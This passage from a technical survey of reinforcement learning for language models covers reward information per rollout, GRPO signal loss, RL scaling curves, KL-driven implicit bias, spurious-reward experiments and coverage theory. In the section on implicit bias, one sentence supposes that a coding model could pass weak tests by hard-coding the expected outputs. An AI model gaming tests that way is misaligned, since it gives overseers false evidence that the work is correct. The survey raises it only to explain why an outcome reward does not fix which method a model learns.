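Picking out one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from one token of pre-training text. A model that already predicts text well learns less, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. For reinforcement learning, he takes 10,000 tokens as a plausible length for a long reasoning rollout, so one bit per rollout is 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. On a software task that takes a million tokens, the model learns at most one bit from the whole rollout.

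Even one bit is the best case, because a reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a pass rate of $p$, the average information in a reward is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure carries less than 0.02 bits, so the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt. In supervised training, by contrast, if there is one right answer and the model gives it probability $p$, seeing that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is larger for a worse model.

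| Pass rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the right answer | Chance that 16 rollouts all score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 98% |

Ord presents these figures as upper limits. A model may not learn everything in its training signal, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Developers can raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

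### Prompts that teach nothing

The last column of the table matters for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. If a prompt's pass rate is $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group pass or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, and the group then gives no signal. At a 1% pass rate, this happens in 85% of groups of 16. Groups of 64 reduce that to 53% but need four times as many rollouts per prompt. Very easy prompts have the same problem, and at a 99% pass rate 85% of groups of 16 again give no signal.

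Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested two changes to training. They excluded a prompt from the loss when all of the model's answers to it got the same score, and they permanently dropped any prompt once the model had passed it at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the performance that their fitted curves predicted for very long runs.

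Low pass rates slow learning even when the model has unlimited rollouts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved this before most of the current work on reasoning models. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$, they showed that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\big(\text{std}_{y}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the parameters, and the standard deviation is over the model's own answers $y$. If nearly all the answers score the same, the expected gradient is close to zero, whether that score is excellent or terrible. The factor $L$ makes the bound loose for long rollouts, but a small example shows the effect directly.

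Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability $p$. Averaged over the model's samples, the policy gradient raises the correct answer's logit at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, while SFT on the correct answer raises it at a rate proportional to $1-p$. When $p$ is 0.1%, SFT is a thousand times faster. Over many small steps, the policy gradient takes 1,013 units of training time to raise the correct answer's probability from 0.1% to 50%, and SFT takes 7.9. GRPO partly closes this gap by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group.

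Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of them, many prompts had low rewards with almost no variation. The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly every answer was equally bad. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning had more effect on prompts with more varied rewards, with a correlation of 0.48, compared with only 0.05 for SFT.

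Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and rewarding entropy did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. DeepSeek was able to skip this phase for R1-Zero, probably because its base model already solved some AIME problems.

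### Large gains from few bits

Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within tens or hundreds of updates, although these figures suggest it should be very slow. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems for 200 steps. The model's single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet, a puzzle task outside the training data, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run had 5.3 million rollouts, and so at most 5.3 million bits of reward. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a model would get that much information from about 1.8 million tokens of pre-training text, or roughly a dozen novels.

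The gains needed few steps and few bits of reward, but a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts at every step, each up to 16,384 tokens long, so their 200 steps took 1.6 million rollouts.

If the rewards contain so little information, a small number of parameters should be able to store what the model learns. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues, tested this using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

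$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, rank 1 gives about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 8 billion parameters in the full model.

On two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA matched the best accuracy from training every weight, within the noise of the runs. Thinking Machines Lab had predicted this from the same information argument. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward, far less than 3 million parameters can store. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity.

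In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by changing only 13 parameters. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is far too little to store a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability. However, Qwen2.5 is a favourable choice for such an experiment because its pre-training included data that improves mathematics performance. Thinking Machines Lab avoided the model in its main comparison because that data makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning added.

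Small adapters also matched full training on small and medium-sized supervised datasets. Reinforcement learning might therefore need little capacity because the pretrained model was already close to the desired behaviour, rather than because the rewards carried little information. Varying the reward would help distinguish these explanations. A process reward carries more bits per rollout than an outcome reward, so if information determines the capacity needed, training with process rewards should require higher-rank adapters.

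### Are the few bits better bits?

A speculative explanation for the fast gains is that a reward carries few bits, but all of them are about the task. Ord makes a milder version of this point, that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while much of what pre-training teaches has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Demonstrations have the same problem on a smaller scale, since SFT trains the model to reproduce the writer's phrasing along with the steps that make the answer correct. On this view, most of the information in supervised training acts as noise if the goal is to succeed at one task.

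The explanation also accounts for why reinforcement learning depends on pre-training. A few bits of relevant information can adjust a model that is already close to solving a task, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. The explanation is weakest on credit assignment. The update also changes the probability of thousands of tokens that made no difference to the result, so the gradient from a single rollout is noisy too.

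Researchers could test this explanation by using a very large number of rollouts to estimate the direction in parameter space that most improves success on a task. They could then measure how much of an ordinary policy-gradient update points in that direction and compare it with an SFT update of the same size. The demonstrations would have to come from a source other than the model, because SFT on the model's own successes is almost the same update as a policy gradient. If the explanation is right, the SFT update should point mostly in other directions, and SFT should raise the success rate faster when its loss covers only the tokens that decide whether the answer is correct.

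Ord reconciles the argument with the success of reasoning models differently. He suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but that the scarcity of information will keep the gains narrow. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Training on mathematics improved results on unfamiliar mathematics tests, but barely helped with code or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

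Scarce information can't be the whole reason. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 40,000 written mathematics solutions, each containing far more information than a reward. One model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, got worse across the tests outside mathematics. Pre-training may produce broad abilities mainly because its text covers so many subjects.

### Fitting a curve to the gains

Developers can forecast the results of pre-training unusually well. The loss on new text falls as a power law in compute, which means each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), such laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can predict a model's performance from models trained with much less compute.

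Khatri and colleagues tried to make reinforcement learning similarly predictable, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems and measured the average pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They then fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

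where $R(C)$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. The model makes half of its total gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, a run achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

The learning curve in the two-answer example has a similar S-shape. Under the policy gradient, the probability of the correct answer takes 95 units of training time to rise from 1% to 10%, only 27 to rise from 10% to 90%, and another 95 to reach 99%. Real training averages over thousands of prompts at different points on such curves.

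For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's predicted ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

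The ceiling depends on the training recipe, sometimes on details that no current theory would identify as important. In one early comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the predicted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But once the researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, undoing the precision change made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short comparison would have wrongly favoured shorter answers.

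These forecasts are much more limited than those for pre-training. Each one applies to a fixed model and dataset, and Khatri and colleagues had to complete roughly a third to a half of a run to predict the rest. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rises quickly and doesn't follow the later curve. The method also needs a stable recipe, and their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

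### Which curve is right?

Tan and colleagues did fit a power law, using 63 training runs on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They defined the test loss $L$ as the share of problems the model fails, and modelled it for a model with $N$ parameters as

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

Here $E(N)$ sets the starting level, and $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency, which rises with model size towards a limit of $K_{\max}$. A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's efficiency well. But the formula also implies that the failure rate approaches zero as compute grows, and that prediction failed in Khatri and colleagues' longest run. The power law may describe the rising part of the curve well but not predict where the rise ends.

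*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that short runs cannot reliably identify the ceiling. It instead uses a straight line, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported log-linear gains like this in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both the straight line and the S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over those first steps. Afterwards, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems flattened out as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The researchers also proved that,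 in a simplified model with one training prompt, both curves closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence about what will happen at ten times the compute.

The starting model can also help predict performance after reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out move sequences, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, models with lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as that amount increased. Models that had seen more pre-training data also improved faster. The same patterns appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

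We would expect this from the information argument, since a better starting model passes more often and so wastes fewer groups on hard puzzles. It is still worth spending some compute on reinforcement learning. Under the fitted law, single-attempt accuracy is highest when reinforcement learning gets about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. The larger models also had larger total budgets.

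## When many behaviours would earn the same reward, which one does training produce?

An outcome reward depends only on the result, so every policy that always gets the right result earns the same reward. A coding model can pass a weak set of tests with a correct program or with one that simply returns the expected outputs. A mathematics model can get full marks by working a problem out or by remembering the answer from pre-training. The learning curve shows how often the model succeeds, but not which method it uses. The reward doesn't determine which method the model learns, so some other part of the training process does. If training systematically favours one kind of policy, researchers call that tendency an implicit bias, because nobody wrote it into the objective.

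### A tie that theory can break

In a few cases of supervised learning, a theorem identifies the solution that training will reach. Take a linear classifier, which labels a point $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights. If one choice of $w$ separates the two classes in the training data, infinitely many others usually do too, and all of them make zero errors. Gradient descent on the logistic loss,

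$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label, 1 or −1, nevertheless turns $w$ towards one particular direction:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\; \min_i\; y_i\, w \cdot x_i.$$

This is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest example.

Once the classifier has every example right, making $w$ longer still lowers the loss, so $w$ grows without limit. Each example pulls on $w$ with a strength of about $e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}$, so an example with a score of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a score of 10. As $w$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary come to provide almost all of the pull, so they determine its direction. The direction $w$ approaches doesn't depend on the starting weights, but $w$ approaches it slowly. Halving the remaining error in direction requires roughly squaring the number of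 steps.

The known results are weaker for deep networks, and there seems to be no comparable theorem for reinforcement learning of language models. Ties between policies also matter more in reinforcement learning. In supervised training, a demonstration gives a target for every token, so the open question is mostly what the model will do on new inputs. With an outcome reward, different policies can earn the same reward even on the training prompts.

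### The closest perfect policy

The best answer so far is that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting policy. In the quadratic example, any mixture of factoring and completing the square earns a perfect score, but some mixtures have a larger KL divergence from the starting policy than others.

| Policy | Factoring | Completing the square | Guessing | KL divergence from the start |
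|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Closest perfect policy | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always factor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always complete the square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

A simple procedure produces the closest perfect policy: sample answers from the starting model, throw away the wrong ones and match the distribution of what remains. Factoring stays 2.5 times as probable as completing the square. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this filtering always gives the perfect policy with the smallest divergence from the start. They also prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and some regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to

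$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model, $P^*$ is the set of policies with a perfect score, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the network can represent, which the theorem assumes is convex.

The theorem rests on an idealised update that alternates two complete projections, one onto the perfect policies and one back onto the policies the network can represent. Ordinary training takes small steps instead, and in the quadratic example small steps on the logits lead somewhere else. Averaged over the model's samples, the logit of method $a$ changes at the rate

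$$\frac{dz_a}{dt} = p_a\,(r_a - V),$$

where $p_a$ is the method's probability, $r_a$ is its reward and $V$ is the model's current success rate. Factoring's logit therefore starts by rising 2.5 times as fast as that of completing the square, and the gap widens. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it factors with probability 0.90 and completes the square with probability 0.09. In the limit it only factors.

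Always factoring is almost twice as far from the starting policy as the closest perfect policy is, but much closer than always completing the square. The theorem is therefore more convincing as a description of a tendency than as an exact prediction. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, and will take the model to the most distant policy in the table if every demonstration completes the square.

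### Staying close and forgetting less

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the principle by measuring forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they compared SFT with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held the model near its starting point. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and coding.

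Training settings affect how much a model forgets as it improves on a new task, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could achieve. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' Gemma model got worse outside mathematics after SFT on written solutions.

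To find out what drives forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough that they could train a network on it to convergence many times. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on those pictures.

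When the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task, the results from all the training methods followed a single curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the digit task and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% on the digit task, depending on how the researchers measured it.

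They then controlled the divergence directly in the digit task, where they could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the original network's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the answers a model is trained to give than on the training algorithm.

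A further comparison, on the chemistry questions, separated the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of making wrong ones less likely, since GRPO does both. A simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, an offline method that contrasts supplied good and bad answers, behaved much like SFT. The benefit therefore came from on-policy data, whereas Lai and colleagues (2025) credited learning from negative examples.

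The researchers also rejected the idea that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities by changing only a few weights. In their runs, few weights changed because training used bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds very small updates to zero. Training in a more precise format changed more weights and gave the same performance.

The language model evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and nobody has explained why a shift on a new task should damage unrelated abilities. The theorem and the measurements use opposite directions of the KL divergence. The theorem is about minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to any answer the base model might give. On the digit task the theorem's version still explained 93% of the variation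 in forgetting, so the mismatch may matter little in practice.

### Gains from random rewards

If training strengthens habits that a base model already has, it might improve some models even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found such an improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

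| An answer earns a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| it matches a wrong answer that the base model often gives | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

The advantage of correct rewards was clearer on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. There the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The results also depended on the model family, as Llama models and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly did not improve or got worse with the spurious rewards.

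Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its solutions and predict the output without running the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of them right, compared with 28.0% of its other answers. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

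The researchers got a similar effect without any training by forcing the model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers but did better without it, and its gains came almost entirely from no longer writing code.

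Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the boxed-expression reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them still reinforces mostly correct reasoning.

### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

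A reward assigned by coin flip doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so right and wrong answers get the same expected advantage, zero. Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's clipping still pushes the model in a consistent direction.

With the usual limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping takes effect once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value. Inside that range, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Above the range, clipping removes the upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. Below the range, it removes the downward pushes, so the probability tends to rise again. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why this favours tokens that are already probable. A token with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one. A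 token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction applies to it.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps, although the runs varied widely and some improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

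In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this calculation compares only the sizes of the two. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal averages out to zero, while a small but consistent bias can build up over hundreds of steps.

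Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. When trained without clipping, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

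To explain the difference, they calculate how much advantage random rewards take away from correct answers. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the expected loss, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}.$$

In a group of 16 with 12 correct answers, the average loss is 3, which is also the total advantage those 12 answers would have received from accurate rewards. Their total advantage is therefore zero on average, and the same holds for any number of correct answers, $n_c$. The variance of the loss shrinks as $n_c$ rises from half the group towards all of it, so the calculation can explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

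Some researchers doubt that there is a consistent effect to explain. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and could make it worse, and attributed the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and flaws in evaluation.

### Remembered answers and low starting scores

MATH-500 is an old public benchmark, so its problems may have been in the Qwen models' pre-training data. To check, Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct final answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

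Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, with 5 or 10 calculation steps each. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave little or no improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. These results are the best evidence that memorised answers account for much of the effect on MATH-500. The control is imperfect because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways, and a behaviour that helps on one may not help on the other.

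Contamination and clipping can work together, since a memorised answer already has a high probability under the model. Chen and colleagues object that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to make similar gains despite possible contamination, which suggests that contamination is not sufficient. They add that the distilled Llama model did improve, but they note that its base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement doesn't show that gains are possible without contamination.

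*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the effect inside the network and links particular layers to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. Its tests count every question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule could also include questions the model began to answer correctly for another reason, such as a better answer format.

Part of the gain also reflects a low starting score. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math with its official prompt, but Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without the chat template, the standard text that developers wrap around a user's message. Training mostly raised its accuracy to the level it could already reach without the template. A follow-up page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default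 prompt.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training, if it is supposed to improve reasoning. The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 recommends using random rewards as a control and testing new methods on several model families. Without these checks, a researcher could easily credit a new reward with gains on Qwen that random rewards would also have produced.

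### The habits of Qwen and Llama

Even accurate rewards can have very different effects on models of similar size. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning produced large gains for Qwen but only marginal ones for Llama. One hypothesis is that Qwen already had useful habits that training could reinforce, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake.

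Cai and colleagues tested how much such habits matter by teaching them to models before reinforcement learning. They wrote puzzle solutions in which the solver takes a chosen number of wrong turns, recognises each one and returns to the last good step. They trained models on these solutions with SFT, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. In Countdown, one of the puzzles, the solver must reach a target number by combining four to six given numbers.

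| Wrong turns in each Countdown solution | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 44.4% |

Given the same preparation, Llama performed nearly as well as Qwen, which suggests that much of the usual gap comes from how the models behave before reinforcement learning. The results also show that backtracking helps on this puzzle. But the two models were already level when the solutions contained no backtracking, so the results don't show that a lack of backtracking is why Llama usually does worse.

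The best amount also depended on the task. On ARC-1D, a set of easier pattern puzzles, both models did best with no wrong turns. On Sudoku, Qwen did best with five and Llama with ten, reaching 28.9% and 26.9%. Without any preparation, reinforcement learning failed on Sudoku, and the reward stayed at about 0.1 out of 1. Cai and colleagues gave 0.1 for an answer in the right format, so every policy that formatted its answers properly but never solved a puzzle earned the same reward.

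## How does the base model decide what reinforcement learning can find?

Cai and colleagues' unprepared models made no progress on Sudoku because they had no successes to reinforce. With an outcome reward, a model learns nothing useful until it first succeeds. How long the first success takes depends on the base model's coverage, which is how much probability it already gives to good answers.

### Ten steps in a row

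Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$ when all the earlier ones are right. An attempt succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, so the model needs $1/p^{10}$ attempts on average to produce its first full solution. Now suppose a checker judges every step, and the model can retry a wrong step without starting again. Each step then takes $1/p$ tries on average, and the whole solution takes $10/p$.

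| Chance of getting each step right | Full attempts needed | Chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a success | Step-level tries needed with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 99.9% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 1.6% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | about 2 in a billion | 100 |

The saving is larger than the table shows, because each full attempt contains ten steps. At $p = 0.5$, the model writes about 10,000 steps without checking and 20 with checking.

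If the steps of a solution aren't checked individually, their probabilities multiply, so long solutions are hard to find even for a good model. A model that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.9$ needs about 38,000 full attempts on average to find a correct 100-step solution. If each step is checked before the next, the model needs only about 111 single-step tries, because the average numbers of tries for the steps add. Improvements in the base model also multiply across steps, so raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a correct ten-step solution 357 times as likely.

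Real problems are often easier than this example, because many have several correct solutions, whose probabilities add up, and because a reasoning model can notice and fix a mistake within the same attempt. But the checker in this example never makes an error, and few real checkers are that reliable.

### Coverage and next-token loss

Pre-training minimises the average log loss rather than maximising coverage, so a model with a lower loss can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose two models face 100 problems, each with one correct solution. Model A gives every correct solution a probability of 1 in 1,000. Model B gives 95 of the solutions a probability of 50% and the other five a probability of $e^{-200}$, which is roughly the probability of a 1,000-token solution if each token has a probability of 82%. The average loss is 6.9 for A and 10.7 for B, but with 16 attempts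 per problem, A solves 1.6% of the problems and B solves 95%. Nearly all of B's loss comes from the five problems it has no realistic chance of solving.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average with a measure of how often the model falls far short. Their coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

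where $\pi_D$ is the distribution that produced the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. It is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the probability that the data gives them. Despite the name, lower is better: with $N = 16$, the profile is 100% for model A and 5% for model B. The researchers prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best one. With an automatic check, the success rate of Best-of-N is simply pass@N.

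They also trained small models on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence from the data fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. The final divergence grew in proportion to the length of the solutions, while the final coverage stayed the same.

Next-token training improves coverage because its logarithmic loss penalises large shortfalls in probability. If the model gives a training answer $N$ times less probability than the true distribution does, its loss on that answer is higher by $\log N$. A model that does this on many answers fits the training data worse than the true distribution does, so training that finds the best-fitting model won't produce it.

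A few answers can still make the average loss enormous. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases, and the training set has 500 cases. There is a 61% chance that the event never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, the best-fitting model gives it zero probability, and the expected loss on new data is infinite. Yet the model still covers 999 of every 1,000 cases, so the omission hardly affects its usefulness for later training.

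Chen and colleagues turn this into a general bound. For $n$ training examples and a class of models $\Pi$ that contains the true distribution, the best-fitting model satisfies

$$\text{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\Pi, \varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\Pi,\, c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a constant. Here $\mathcal{N}(\Pi, \varepsilon)$ is the number of models it takes to approximate every member of $\Pi$ to within $\varepsilon$ in log-probability, and its logarithm does the same job as $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ in the supervised guarantee. The first term shrinks as the number of attempts $N$ grows. The second term needs only a very rough approximation of the class. The length of the answers does not appear directly in either, whereas the KL divergence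 can grow in proportion to length even for a linear model with a single feature.

The bound applies to the best-fitting model, which training may not find. In linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can give coverage that worsens in proportion to answer length, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. They also propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament. For each checkpoint, the developer counts the held-out answers to which a rival checkpoint gives at least $N$ times as much probability, and picks the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. On the graph task, the tournament selected checkpoints with better pass@N than choosing the lowest divergence did.

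These results can be reconciled with Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, where pre-training loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning almost perfectly. The theory shows only that loss and coverage don't have to move together, and they still can across models trained on similar data.

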